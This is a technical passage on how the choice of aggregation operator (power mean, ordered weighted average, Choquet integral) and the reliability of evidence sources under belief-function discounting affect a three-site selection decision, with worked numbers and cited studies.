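Compensation can be measured as the number of points on one criterion that make up for losing one point on another, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. In a weighted sum with weights of 0.5 on cost and 0.3 on safety, 0.6 points of cost make up for one point of safety, whether the safety score is 90 or 10. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) call an operator fully compensatory if this rate is constant. An operator is partially compensatory if the rate rises as the poorer score falls, and non-compensatory if no gain elsewhere can lift the total above what the worst score allows.

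### The power mean

The weighted power mean covers all three cases with one parameter, p:

M = (w₁v₁ᵖ + w₂v₂ᵖ + w₃v₃ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

The weights add up to 1. At p = 1 the power mean is the weighted arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the weighted geometric mean, v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ and so on. At p = −1 it is the weighted harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Values of p above 1 reward unbalanced options, so an analyst worried that high scores compensate too much for low ones tests values from 1 downwards.

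| p | Operator | A | B | C | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weighted mean | 64.0 | 61.0 | 56.0 | A |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 61.3 | 60.6 | 54.9 | A |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 58.5 | 60.2 | 54.1 | B |
| −∞ | Minimum | 40 | 50 | 50 | B and C tie |

A loses 5.5 points between the first row and the third, while B, whose scores are closer together, loses less than one. A and B tie near p = −0.32. The full ranking changes again near p = −3.3, where C overtakes A.

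A switching value of −0.32 means little to a stakeholder, but the formula in da Silva Vieira and colleagues' review turns it into a rate of substitution. The number of cost points that make up for one point of safety is

(weight on safety / weight on cost) × (cost score / safety score)^(1 − p)

A's cost score is twice its safety score, so the rate at A is 0.6 × 2^(1 − p). This gives 0.6 for the weighted mean, 1.2 for the geometric mean, 2.4 for the harmonic mean, and about 1.5 at p = −0.32. A is therefore the best site as long as the authority would give up less than about 1.5 points on the cost score for one more point of safety at a site as cheap and unsafe as A.

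Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, avoid choosing p by reporting an interval for each option, from its lowest score up to its arithmetic mean. If one option's interval lies entirely above another's, that option is better at any degree of compensation. With the weighted mean as the upper end, the intervals here are 40 to 64 for A, 50 to 61 for B and 50 to 56 for C. They all overlap, so the test can't rank any option above another. The test is stricter than necessary because it can compare B's score at one value of p with C's at another. When both are scored with the same p, B beats C at every finite value of p up to 1.

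The table also doesn't show that, under any rule except the weighted mean, the result can depend on whether the analyst averages uncertain scores first or totals each outcome first. A's safety score of 40, for example, is the average of 60 on sound ground, which has a probability of 0.6, and 10 on unsound ground. If the analyst totals each outcome first using the geometric mean (p = 0), A scores 69.3 on sound ground and 40.5 on unsound ground, which averages to 57.8. B totals 65.4 or 55.3, which averages to 60.4. B therefore wins at p = 0, and the switching value moves from −0.32 to about 0.41.

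Totalling the scores within each outcome before averaging is the better practice. Compensation concerns the outcome the authority actually gets, and averaging first replaces the safety score of 10 with a moderate 40. The calculations below still start from the average scores because they are easier to follow, but they overrate a site with one very bad possible outcome.

### The zero of the scale

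If the authority adds 100 to every score, the sites themselves don't change, and every weighted mean rises by 100. But under the harmonic mean, A now leads B by 162.1 to 160.7, whereas before it trailed by 58.5 to 60.2. The switching value of p drops from −0.32 to about −2.6. Subtracting 30 from every score has the opposite effect, and B then wins even under the geometric mean, by 30.2 to 27.9.

This happens because the power mean responds to ratios between scores. A's cost score is twice its safety score on the original scale, but only about 1.3 times on the new one (180 against 140), so the site looks more balanced. A sweep of p is therefore meaningful only if the scale has a meaningful zero, and on most value scales the zero is arbitrary.

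Mazziotta and Pareto rescaled five indicators of wellbeing for 20 Italian regions so that each had an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. No region has a wider gap between its arithmetic and geometric means than Campania, whose scores run from 75.6 to 98.8, but its means are still close, at 86.0 and 85.7. The choice between the two operators hardly matters on this scale, mostly because the scores are so far from zero.

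The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) deliberately shifts the zero point when it tests the geometric mean, adding 50 to the scores before taking the mean and subtracting 50 afterwards. The shift prevents a single zero score from reducing a country's mean to zero and, also by design, softens the penalty for countries with unbalanced scores. Applying the same shift to the three sites widens A's lead under the geometric mean from 0.8 points to 1.8. The 50 is thus a second parameter for compensation, and a test that sweeps the first should sweep this one too.

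Even measures of compensation depend on where the scale starts. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared a balanced country, which scores 0.4 on each of five indicators, with a polarised one, which scores 1 on two of them and 0 on the other three. Under an index that subtracts a penalty for imbalance, the polarised country's score is 62% of the balanced country's if the scale starts at 0, and 90% on the index's own scale, which starts at 70.

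In 2004, Ebert and Welsch worked out which operators suit which scales, as the OECD handbook reports. A weighted sum is meaningful for scales that share a unit, even if each has its own zero. The geometric mean suits positive quantities with a true zero and unrelated units, such as tonnes and kilometres, because changing tonnes to kilograms multiplies every option's result by the same factor.

In *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, Wolfert (2026) draws the strictest conclusion, that the weighted mean is the only admissible operator, because preference scores have no absolute zero and only differences between them carry meaning. Wolfert first standardises each criterion by subtracting the mean score over the options and dividing by the standard deviation. This does not change the ranking of the three sites, because the scores on all three criteria happen to have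 the same standard deviation.

But the standard deviation depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a site D that scores 0 on cost, 50 on safety and 60 on environment. With a weighted mean of 27, D is not a serious candidate, but its cost score more than doubles the standard deviation on cost, so each point of cost counts for less than half as much as before. The standardised ranking becomes B, C, A, D. Wolfert's argument against power means on value scales is sound, but the ranking it leads to is unique only for a fixed list of options.

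An authority that wants to sweep p should first set a zero it can defend for each criterion. For safety, zero might be the level at which a site would be worthless however cheap it was. An operator that gives a site an overall score of zero when it scores zero on any criterion would then match the authority's judgement.

### The ordered weighted average

Ronald Yager introduced the *ordered weighted average* (OWA) in 1988. It attaches weights to positions in the sorted list of scores instead of to criteria. The analyst sorts an option's scores from best to worst, multiplies the best by u₁, the second best by u₂ and so on, and adds the results. The weights u add up to 1. The operator returns the highest score if all the weight is on the first position, and the lowest if it is all on the last.

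The parameter to sweep is the *orness*, which measures how far the weight leans towards the best scores. For n criteria, *A Distance Measure for Random Permutation Set* (2025) gives it as

orness = [(n − 1)u₁ + (n − 2)u₂ + … + uₙ₋₁] / (n − 1)

Orness is 1 for the maximum, 0.5 for the ordinary average and 0 for the minimum. The name comes from logic, where an "or" is satisfied if one condition holds, while an "and" needs them all.

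For the three sites, take position weights of 1/3 + t, 1/3 and 1/3 − t. The orness is then 0.5 + t. A's sorted scores are 80, 60 and 40, B's are 70, 60 and 50, and C's are 80, 50 and 50, so the totals are

- A: 60 + 40t
- B: 60 + 20t
- C: 60 + 30t

At an orness of 0.5, all three sites total 60. The ranking reverses there, from B, C, A just below 0.5 to A, C, B just above it. Much of this apparent extreme sensitivity arises because plain OWA does not use the weights on cost, safety and environment, so the totals would be the same if the authority cared only about cost.

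OWA is symmetric, so swapping two of an option's scores never changes its total. *RIGA* (2023), a paper on a search method that uses OWA, describes this as natural when the objectives represent individual people's points of view in a collective decision. There is good reason to treat citizens alike, but none to treat cost and environment alike when stakeholders have given them weights of 0.5 and 0.2.

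Weighted versions restore the criterion weights. Yager developed one that uses a curve Q rising from Q(0) = 0 to Q(1) = 1. The analyst again sorts the scores from best to worst and adds up their criterion weights in that order. Each score's new weight is the increase in Q when its criterion weight is added to the sum. Q(x) = x gives the ordinary weighted mean, while Q(x) = x² gives the worst scores more weight than they have in that mean.

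For A, the running sums are 0.5 after cost, 0.7 after environment and 1 after safety. Squaring them gives 0.25, 0.49 and 1, and the successive differences give weights of 0.25 for cost, 0.24 for environment and 0.51 for safety. A's total is 0.25 × 80 + 0.24 × 60 + 0.51 × 40 = 54.8. The same steps give B 57.3, so B wins. With Q(x) = xᵃ, the winner changes from A to B at a ≈ 1.5. The orness of such a curve is 1/(a + 1), so the criterion weights have lowered the switching orness from 0.5 to about 0.40.

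Curves like Q can also express phrases such as "most" or "at least half", called linguistic quantifiers, as numbers. For example, an authority might want a site that does well on most of the criteria, counting each by its weight. In *Sensitivity of multi-criteria decision making to linguistic quantifiers and aggregation means* (2005), Ben-Arieh applied eleven quantifiers and four kinds of mean to four well-documented decision problems. The choice of mean had a relatively small effect on the decision. The effect of the quantifier varied and was largest with the weighted harmonic mean. Ben-Arieh concluded that decision makers can choose the quantifier and the mean according to their own beliefs without harming the result. Four problems are weak evidence for that advice, and the three sites are a counterexample, since fairly mild pessimism replaces A with B.

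Unlike the power mean, OWA keeps its ranking when the same constant is added to every score, because every total rises by that constant. Its ranking can change when the zero moves on only one criterion. If the authority adds 20 points to every site's safety score, each site's weighted mean rises by 6 and the ranking by weighted mean doesn't change. Under plain OWA, A's total becomes 66.7 + 20t and B's becomes 66.7 + 40t, so B now wins above an orness of 0.5 and A wins below it. Sorting a site's scores assumes that 60 on cost is better than 50 on safety, which is justified only if the two scales share a zero as well as a unit.

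### The Choquet integral and interacting criteria

OWA and the power mean apply the same rule to every pair of criteria, but an authority may object to one particular combination. For example, it might let low cost make up for environmental damage but not for poor safety. The *Choquet integral* can represent this because it gives a weight to every set of criteria as well as to each criterion.

These weights form a *capacity*, a function μ that is 0 for the empty set, 1 for the full set, and never decreases when a criterion is added to a set. To find an option's total, the analyst starts with its lowest score, which the option reaches on every criterion, then adds each step up to the next score, multiplied by μ of the set of criteria that reach the higher score. The total is the weighted mean if μ of every set is the sum of its members' weights, and OWA if μ depends only on the number of criteria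 in the set.

The difference between μ of a pair and the sum of its members' separate weights is the *interaction* between the two criteria. Let cost and safety have a positive interaction I, with none between the other pairs. To keep the overall importance of each criterion at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the analyst takes I/2 from the separate weights of both cost and safety. At I = 0.2, the separate weights are 0.4 for cost, 0.2 for safety and 0.2 for environment, and the remaining 0.2 goes to whichever of cost and safety has the lower score. For A and B this gives

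A: 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 60

B: 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 60

So I = 0.2 is the switching value. In general, each site's weighted mean falls by I/2 times the gap between its cost and safety scores. That makes A's total 64 − 20I and B's 61 − 5I, while C stays at 56 because its two scores are equal. C overtakes A at I = 0.4. I cannot exceed 0.6, because at that value safety has no separate weight left. A negative interaction would put the extra weight on the higher of the two scores and help A.

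Sweeping one interaction is easy, but a complete capacity has many more parameters. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) gives the number as 2ⁿ for n criteria, or 1,024 for ten. Analysts therefore usually allow interactions only within pairs, which leaves n(n + 1)/2 − 1 parameters, or 5 for the three-site decision and 54 for ten criteria. Since 54 is still too many to sweep without guidance, it makes sense to ask stakeholders which pairs concern them and sweep those.

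The Choquet integral needs the same comparable scales as OWA. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) cites David Schmeidler's 1986 theorem, which characterises these integrals by a few properties. One is that when two sets of scores rise and fall together, the integral of their sum equals the sum of their integrals. Adding a constant to every score is a case of this, so it cannot change the ranking. Adding 20 to the safety scores alone can change it, because this narrows A's gap between cost and safety to 20 and widens B's to 30, so the interaction that had put A at a disadvantage now favours it.

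### How much methods disagree in practice

Some methods compare options in pairs and count the criteria that favour each, instead of giving each option a total score. The handbook's version adds up the weights of the criteria on which one option beats another, with half the weight for a tie, and picks the ranking with the most total support across all pairs. A beats B on cost and environment, which together have a weight of 0.7. B beats C with a weight of 0.8, and A and C tie with 0.5 each. The best-supported ranking is A, B, C, with 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.0.

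The minimum puts A last and the pairwise rule does not, although specialists class both as non-compensatory. The pairwise rule uses the fact that A is worse than B on safety but not the size of the gap, so A would still beat B with a safety score of 0. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues found the same effect when they compared 17 methods on ten fictitious countries. Two pairwise methods ranked one country sixth even though it had the worst result on both environmental indicators, because it did well on the other three. Choosing a "non-compensatory" method therefore does not guarantee that an option with a disastrous score on one criterion will rank low.

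Pairwise and rank-based rules also disagree with each other. The OECD handbook gives an example with 21 indicators and four countries in which three reasonable rules produce three different winners. Country *a* ranks first on the most indicators, *b* gets the most points when countries earn points for their place in each ranking, and *c* wins every head-to-head comparison. Under rules that award points for places, removing the last-placed option can even reverse the order of the others. In another of the handbook's examples, the order is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, but it becomes *c*, *b*, *a* when *d* is removed.

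Recent comparisons on realistic data usually find that the choice of operator has a smaller effect. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates countries on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, has a rank correlation of 0.982 between its arithmetic and geometric versions (1 would mean identical rankings). Countries moved by 1.13 places on average, and the top two and bottom two kept their places. In da Silva Vieira and colleagues' comparison, 13 of the 16 other methods had a correlation of at least 0.88 with the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean reached 0.97 and the minimum 0.88. Two of the three exceptions took their weights from the data, so they differed in more than the operator. The third, an outranking method called PROMETHEE, had a correlation of 0.75 with the equally weighted mean but 0.90 with a mean that used PROMETHEE's weights.

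A high rank correlation between operators can hide a change in the decision. Under the minimum, all ten of the fictitious countries changed rank, though none by more than two places. Such shifts matter little for an index, but an authority choosing one site needs to know whether the top option changes. Swapping first and second in a list of ten lowers the rank correlation only from 1 to about 0.99. Correlations are also high when most options have balanced scores, because the operators then agree. The decision is still at risk if the leading option has one very poor score, as A does.

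The most thorough published test is the OECD handbook's analysis of the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators. The analysis treats the aggregation operator as one of several uncertain inputs, following an approach that Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola described in 2005. With equal weights, South Korea ranks 5th under a linear sum, 9th under the pairwise rule and 16th under the geometric mean.

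The analysts then ran a simulation on 23 countries. For each trial, they randomly drew one of these three operators, a way of normalising the data, an indicator to leave out (or none), one of three weighting schemes and one of 20 experts to supply the weights. Countries moved an average of almost three places from their published ranks.

| Uncertain input | Share of variance by itself | Share including interactions |
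| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Choice of expert | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Weighting scheme | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Normalisation | 0.000 | 0.008 |

These are the variance-based indices from the tests of weights and scores. The operator by itself explains more of the variance than any other single input, and about half of the variance comes from combinations of inputs. The Netherlands, for instance, did well when the geometric mean was used with one weighting scheme and badly when the pairwise rule was used with another.

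In a second analysis of 72 countries, the handbook's analysts assumed that everyone had agreed on a linear sum. The ranking became much more robust, and the weighting scheme and the choice of expert became the main sources of variation. The analysts concluded that a robust index is very unlikely if the people building it disagree about the operator, and recommended agreeing on one.

### Uncertainty or preference

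The handbook's two analyses correspond to two views of disagreement between operators. On one view, the disagreement is uncertainty, and the analyst should run the calculation with several operators and report or average the results. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, do this for AI models that turn text into lists of numbers. They rank the models under 15 schemes, combining five variants of decision methods with three ways of setting weights, and measure a model's robustness by the variance of its rank across schemes. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making: Reference-Type Methods*, also see value in applying several methods, because the nine they describe can rank the same options differently.

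On the other view, the operator expresses a preference about trade-offs, so the way to choose it is to ask the person who holds that preference. For example, *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (2022) infers the position weights of an OWA from a decision maker's past choices. *New parametric identification method for a preference model* (2024) fits a Choquet integral to a simulated decision maker's ratings, with random errors of three sizes added.

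The result of averaging over operators depends on which operators are included. With the weighted, geometric and harmonic means, A wins under two of the three. If the analyst adds the minimum and the power mean with p = −2, A wins under two of the five, even though the sites and stakeholders are the same. Drilling can settle whether the ground is sound, but there is no way to check a probability of 0.4 for the geometric mean. The 0.245 in the table above also depends on such probabilities, because it is the operator's share of the variance when three particular operators are equally likely.

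Averaging makes more sense when there is no single decision maker. Readers of a published index hold different views on compensation, and a range of ranks shows them how much those differences matter. For the site authority, averaging would hide the useful result that stakeholders who tolerate compensation should choose A and the rest should choose B.

There is also a technical reason to ask. A power mean ranks options in the same order as a weighted sum in which each score has first been transformed by the same curve (vᵖ for a positive p, the logarithm for p = 0, and −vᵖ for a negative p). Lowering p therefore has the same effect as changing the curvature of the value functions. If the analyst built those functions with careful questions, the scores already include this curvature, and a p below 1 would count the same reluctance to accept low scores twice. If the scores are simple rescalings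 of measurements, or quick ratings from 0 to 100, p still has to be chosen.

Two questions would settle the choice of operator for the three sites, if the authority has agreed on a meaningful zero for each score. The first is how many points of cost one more point of safety would be worth at an imaginary site that scores 60 on both. When the scores are equal, this trade-off is the ratio of the two weights under every power mean, so an answer of 0.6 would confirm the weights but would not favour any value of p.

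The second question is about a site like A, which scores 80 on cost and 40 on safety. *If its safety score could rise to 50, how low could its cost score fall before you would rather leave the site as it was?* The analyst would ask this in terms of money and accident rates rather than points. With the present weights, an answer of 74 implies the weighted mean, 70 the geometric mean and 64.5 the harmonic mean.

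A and B tie at an answer of about 68.4 if the analyst averages the scores first, and at about 71.8 if the analyst totals each outcome first. By either calculation, the authority should choose A if the answer is above 71.8 and B if it is below 68.4. Between those values, the choice depends on how the analyst handles uncertainty about the ground under A, and drilling would help more than further questions about compensation. Some stakeholders may refuse to name any figure because they think no saving could justify a site that unsafe. A minimum safety score represents their view better than any value of p.

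## Testing the belief masses and the reliability of sources

The authority's only source on the ground under A is one engineer, who assigned a mass of 0.5 to "sound" and 0.3 to "unsound" and left 0.2 undecided. The engineer might have chosen slightly different masses or might be a poor judge of ground, and these two doubts need different tests.

Masses add up to 1, as weights do, but they are harder to vary because mass can be assigned to any set of possibilities, whereas each weight belongs to one criterion. An analyst who takes mass from one set therefore has to decide which other set receives it. For example, if the engineer takes 0.1 off "sound", that 0.1 has to go to another set.

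| Where the 0.1 goes | Belief in sound ground | Plausibility | Pignistic probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To "undecided" | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| To both other sets, in proportion | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| To "unsound" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Proportional rescaling, the usual convention for weights, would make the engineer surer that the ground is unsound merely because the engineer is less sure that it is sound. The number of masses also grows quickly, because each non-empty set of possibilities can have one. Two possibilities give three such sets, and ten give 1,023.

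With only three masses, the analyst can still work out switching values directly. A leads B as long as the pignistic probability of sound ground stays above 0.4. To lower it to 0.4, the engineer would have to move 0.2 from "sound" to "unsound", or 0.4 from "sound" to "undecided". For larger reports, analysts usually vary one number per source instead.

### Discounting

*Discounting* leaves the report as it is and varies how far the authority trusts it. It multiplies every mass by a reliability r between 0 and 1 and adds the remainder to Ω, the set of all possibilities, which stands for "unknown":

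mᵣ(X) = r × m(X) for every set X other than Ω

mᵣ(Ω) = r × m(Ω) + 1 − r

At r = 0.9, the engineer's masses become 0.45 on sound ground, 0.27 on unsound ground and 0.28 on unknown.

Mercier, Quost and Denœux (2006) explain in *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework* that Shafer introduced this operation on intuitive grounds, and that Smets later derived it from a simple model in which a source is either reliable or not. If the source is reliable, the authority adopts its report unchanged. If it isn't, the report is irrelevant and the authority knows nothing. Pichon (2024), in *Reliability and Dependence in the Combination of Evidence*, gives the example of a broken watch, which may show the right time, but nobody can tell by looking at it whether it does.

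The reliability r is the degree of belief that the source is reliable. The discounted report is then a weighted sum, r times the original report plus 1 − r times total ignorance, which is how *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) defines it. (Many papers work with the discount rate, 1 − r, so a rate of 0.66 means a reliability of 0.34.)

*Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* (2019), a paper on multi-criteria decisions with belief functions, defines a source's reliability as an objective property, its ability to give a correct assessment. Reliability is easy to confuse with importance, but stakeholders can choose how much weight to give safety and can't choose how well an engineer assesses it.

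Discounting also leaves the ratio of the mass on "sound" to the mass on "unsound" unchanged, here at 5 to 3. It therefore tests the effect of doubting the engineer's overall reliability. An analyst who suspects that the engineer leans towards "sound" still has to move mass between the sets.

### How reliable the engineer has to be

After discounting, the belief that the ground is sound is 0.5r and the plausibility that it is sound is 1 − 0.3r. A's average total is 55 + 15p, where p is the probability that the ground is sound, so it lies between 55 + 7.5r and 70 − 4.5r. B's average total is 61.

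| Reliability | Range for p | A's lowest average total | A's total at the pignistic probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 to 0.73 | 61.75 | 63.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 to 0.76 | 61.0 | 63.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.85 | 58.75 | 63.25 |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 55.0 | 62.5 |

A cautious authority, meaning one that judges A by its lowest average total, drops A for B when the reliability is below 0.8. An authority that uses the pignistic probability gets

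0.5r + (1 − 0.8r)/2 = 0.5 + 0.1r

which never falls to 0.4. It keeps A at any reliability, including zero.

This result is only weak support for trusting the engineer. At r = 0 the report has no effect, and A wins only because half of the unknown mass goes to sound ground. If most ground in the district were poor, the authority might give sound ground only 30% of the unknown mass. The probability of sound ground would then be 0.3 + 0.26r, and A would lose its lead if r fell below about 0.38. A leads at every reliability only if sound ground gets more than 40% of the unknown mass.

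### Combining several sources

With more than one source, the analyst discounts each report and then combines them. The unnormalised conjunctive rule does this by intersecting sets and multiplying masses:

m₁₂(X) = sum of m₁(Y) × m₂(Z) over all pairs of sets Y and Z whose intersection is X

For this calculation and the ones that build on it, suppose the authority also has an old borehole record from a neighbouring plot. The record gives a belief mass of 0.4 to unsound ground and leaves 0.6 undecided.

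| | Record: unsound (0.4) | Record: undecided (0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer: sound (0.5) | contradiction, 0.20 | sound, 0.30 |
| Engineer: unsound (0.3) | unsound, 0.12 | unsound, 0.18 |
| Engineer: undecided (0.2) | unsound, 0.08 | undecided, 0.12 |

The combined masses are 0.30 on sound ground, 0.38 on unsound ground, 0.12 on undecided and 0.20 on the empty set. The mass on the empty set measures how much the sources conflict. A normalised rule would remove that 0.20 and scale up the other three masses. Without normalisation, belief in sound ground is 0.30 and its plausibility is 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42.

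### Strat's derivatives

Strat (1987), in *The Generation of Explanations Within Evidential Reasoning Systems*, proposed a way to find out which of several sources a conclusion depends on. Strat and Lowrance (1989), in *Explaining Evidential Analyses*, described a working version, built when expert systems that used belief functions had only the most rudimentary means of explaining their conclusions. Kowalski, Zocholl and Jousselme (2020), in *Explainability in threat assessment with evidential networks and sensitivity spaces*, used sensitivity analysis for a similar purpose.

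Strat's method gives each source a reliability. It then differentiates the belief and the plausibility of the conclusion with respect to each reliability, at the point where all the reliabilities are 1. The signs of a source's two derivatives show what kind of effect it has on the conclusion.

| Derivative of belief | Derivative of plausibility | Effect of the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | Supports the conclusion |
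| Negative | Negative | Opposes it |
| Positive | Negative | Reduces ignorance without taking a side |
| Negative | Positive | Adds confusion |

Strat had to estimate the derivatives numerically, by lowering one reliability slightly and measuring how much the belief changed. Xu and Smets proved that this is unnecessary if the analyst leaves out normalisation, because the derivative is then the result with the source minus the result without it.

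The proof follows from the weighted sum. A discounted report is r times the original report plus 1 − r times total ignorance. The unnormalised rule only multiplies this source's masses by those of the other sources and adds up the products, so the combined result is a weighted sum with the same coefficients. Combining the other sources with total ignorance changes nothing, because the intersection of any set with Ω is the set itself. Therefore

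Bel(r) = r × Bel(with the source) + (1 − r) × Bel(without it)

This is a straight line in r, and its slope is the difference between the two beliefs. Plausibility works the same way.

In the borehole example, the engineer's evidence raises belief in sound ground from 0 to 0.30 and lowers its plausibility from 0.60 to 0.42. The derivatives are +0.30 and −0.18, so this evidence reduces ignorance. The record lowers belief from 0.50 to 0.30 and plausibility from 0.70 to 0.42, so it is evidence against sound ground.

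Two of the four sign patterns can't occur under the unnormalised rule because plausibility never rises. Another source can only shrink the sets that carry mass, and a set that shares no member with the conclusion still shares none after it shrinks. A supporting source therefore has a positive derivative for belief and zero for plausibility, and an analyst can't detect confusion without a rule that rescales the masses.

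### The late ship

Xu and Smets apply their theorem to the example of the ship's captain. Loading problems, a forecast of foul weather and maintenance can each delay departure by a day, and bad weather and repairs can each add a day at sea. The captain has evidence on the three causes of late departure. The loading report puts 0.3 on a delay and 0.5 on no delay, and leaves 0.2 undecided. The evidence on the forecast puts 0.2 on foul weather and 0.6 on fair weather, and that on maintenance puts 0.95 on no maintenance taking place.

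With all three, the belief that the ship will be at most one day late is 0.266 and the plausibility is 0.791. For a delay of four days or more, the belief is 0.009 and the plausibility is 0.221.

| Evidence on | At most one day late: belief | Plausibility | Four days or more: belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | +0.266 | −0.155 | +0.009 | −0.251 |
| Loading | +0.181 | −0.058 | +0.009 | −0.172 |
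| Maintenance | +0.084 | 0 | 0 | −0.129 |

The maintenance evidence supports a delay of at most one day and opposes a delay of four or more, while the other two pieces of evidence reduce ignorance about both without clearly favouring either. The maintenance evidence still contributes the least, perhaps because skipping maintenance in the model saves a day in port but makes repairs at sea more likely.

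Without the forecast, the belief falls from 0.266 to zero. Foul weather can delay the ship by a day in port and another at sea, so if the captain knows nothing about the forecast, the other evidence cannot rule out a two-day delay.

The three contributions add up to 0.531, twice the belief they are meant to explain. This happens because a short delay depends on several conditions holding at once, and their masses multiply. For example, if a conclusion needs two facts from different sources, with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.6, the belief in it is 0.3. Removing either source removes all of that belief, so each contributes 0.3 and the contributions add up to 0.6.

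The sources' contributions can also add up to less than the combined belief. If two independent sources each assign a mass of 0.9 to sound ground, the combined belief is 0.99, and removing either source lowers it by only 0.09. Each derivative measures the effect of removing one source while keeping the others, so an analyst who discarded both sources because their derivatives were small would be left with no evidence.

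### How much information a source brings

Xu and Smets also use a measure of information that Smets had defined earlier. It starts from the *commonality* of a set X, written q(X), which is the total mass on all sets that contain X. The information in a report is

I = −(sum of log q(X) over all sets X)

Total ignorance has a commonality of 1 for every set, so its information is zero. When the analyst combines independent reports about the same question, their commonalities multiply, so their information adds.

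The engineer's commonalities are 0.7 for sound ground, 0.5 for unsound ground and 0.2 for the pair, which gives 2.66 with natural logarithms. The borehole record gives 1.02, and the combined report gives the sum of the two, 3.68.

In a network like the captain's, where the evidence affects the conclusion through other variables, this additivity holds only under further conditions, mainly that the sources are conditionally independent given the conclusion. Xu and Smets therefore measure how much each source adds when the others are already present. Maintenance adds 102.95, the forecast 67.60 and loading 60.47, so maintenance is the most important source by this measure, although it contributes least to the belief in a short delay.

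The measure depends heavily on how much mass a source leaves undecided. If the engineer put 0.6 on "sound", 0.38 on "unsound" and only 0.02 on "undecided", the information would double to 5.31, while the pignistic probability would move only from 0.60 to 0.61, which would hardly matter to someone choosing a site. Although the measure indicates reasonably well who has committed to an opinion, it is a poor guide to whose opinion could change the decision.

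### From a derivative to a switch

Strat's derivatives come closer to the decision, but they still leave out how far away the switch is. If an option's lead is a straight line in r, the reliability at which the lead disappears is

r = 1 − (lead at full reliability) / (slope of the lead)

For the cautious authority, A leads by 1.5 at full reliability and the slope is 7.5, so the decision switches at r = 1 − 1.5/7.5 = 0.8. With the pignistic probability, the lead is 3 and the slope is 1.5, which gives r = 1 − 3/1.5 = −1. Reliability can't be negative, so the decision never switches.

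A source with a large slope may be unable to change the decision, as the captain's sources show. Suppose the captain will promise a delivery date only if belief in a short delay exceeds 0.2. The captain then won't make the promise if the reliability of the forecast drops below 0.75, that of loading below 0.64, or that of maintenance below 0.22. If the threshold were 0.05, only a drop in the forecast's reliability could prevent the promise. The slope for loading would still be 0.181, but belief in a short delay would be 0.085 without the loading evidence, which is above the new threshold.

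The formula fails under a normalised rule, because the conflict that the rule divides out changes with r. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (Cohen, 2013) gives an extreme example, adapted from Lotfi Zadeh. Two analysts are identifying an object in a photograph. One assigns 0.99 to a field and 0.01 to a forest, and the other assigns 0.99 to a building and 0.01 to a forest. If both are fully reliable, the normalised belief in a forest is 1, because a forest is the only possibility that neither analyst excludes. If their reliabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, it falls to 0.013. The unnormalised belief in a forest rises only from 0.0001 to 0.0004.

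*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (Sulc, 2026) measured the same effect for small changes in the masses. As the conflict between two sources grew from 0.25 to 0.9998, the largest derivative under the normalised rule rose from 1.33 to about 5,000. The largest derivative stayed at 1 under a rule that transfers the conflict to "unknown" instead of dividing it out. An analyst who normalises should therefore recalculate the result over the whole range of r.

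Dependence between sources is harder to correct. Suppose a colleague reads the engineer's notes and submits the same masses as a separate report. Combining the two reports and normalising raises belief in sound ground from 0.5 to 0.64 and A's lowest average total from 62.5 to 64.6, though nobody has learned anything new about the ground. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, distinguish such copying from shared evidence and shared background. *Intégration d'une mesure d'indépendance pour la fusion d'informations* (2015) proposes measuring the sources' independence and weakening their masses accordingly before combining them.

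The reliabilities can also depend on each other. Pichon points out that discounting each source separately assumes they don't. If two laboratories disagree and the authority knows that exactly one of them used a faulty instrument, the right result is an average of the two reports, each weighted by the probability that its laboratory's instrument worked.

### Sources that fail in particular ways

The engineer may be good at recognising sound ground and still miss a hidden cavity, a difference that a single reliability value can't represent. Mercier and colleagues allow for this with contextual discounting, which gives a source a separate reliability for each possible true state.

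Let a be the engineer's reliability when the ground is unsound, and b the reliability when it is sound. The discounted masses are 0.5a on "sound" and 0.3b on "unsound", and the rest is assigned to "unknown". We multiply the mass on "sound" by a because a verdict of "sound" is wrong only when the ground is unsound, so its value depends on how reliably the engineer would notice unsound ground.

A's lowest average total is now 55 + 7.5a, so the cautious authority's threshold of 0.8 applies only to the engineer's ability to detect bad ground, and b doesn't matter.

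The pignistic probability becomes 0.5 + 0.25a − 0.15b, which can fall below 0.4. If the engineer always recognises sound ground (b = 1) but has a reliability below 0.2 on unsound ground, B wins. The finding that A wins whatever the engineer's reliability therefore holds for a single overall reliability, but not for this more realistic kind of error.

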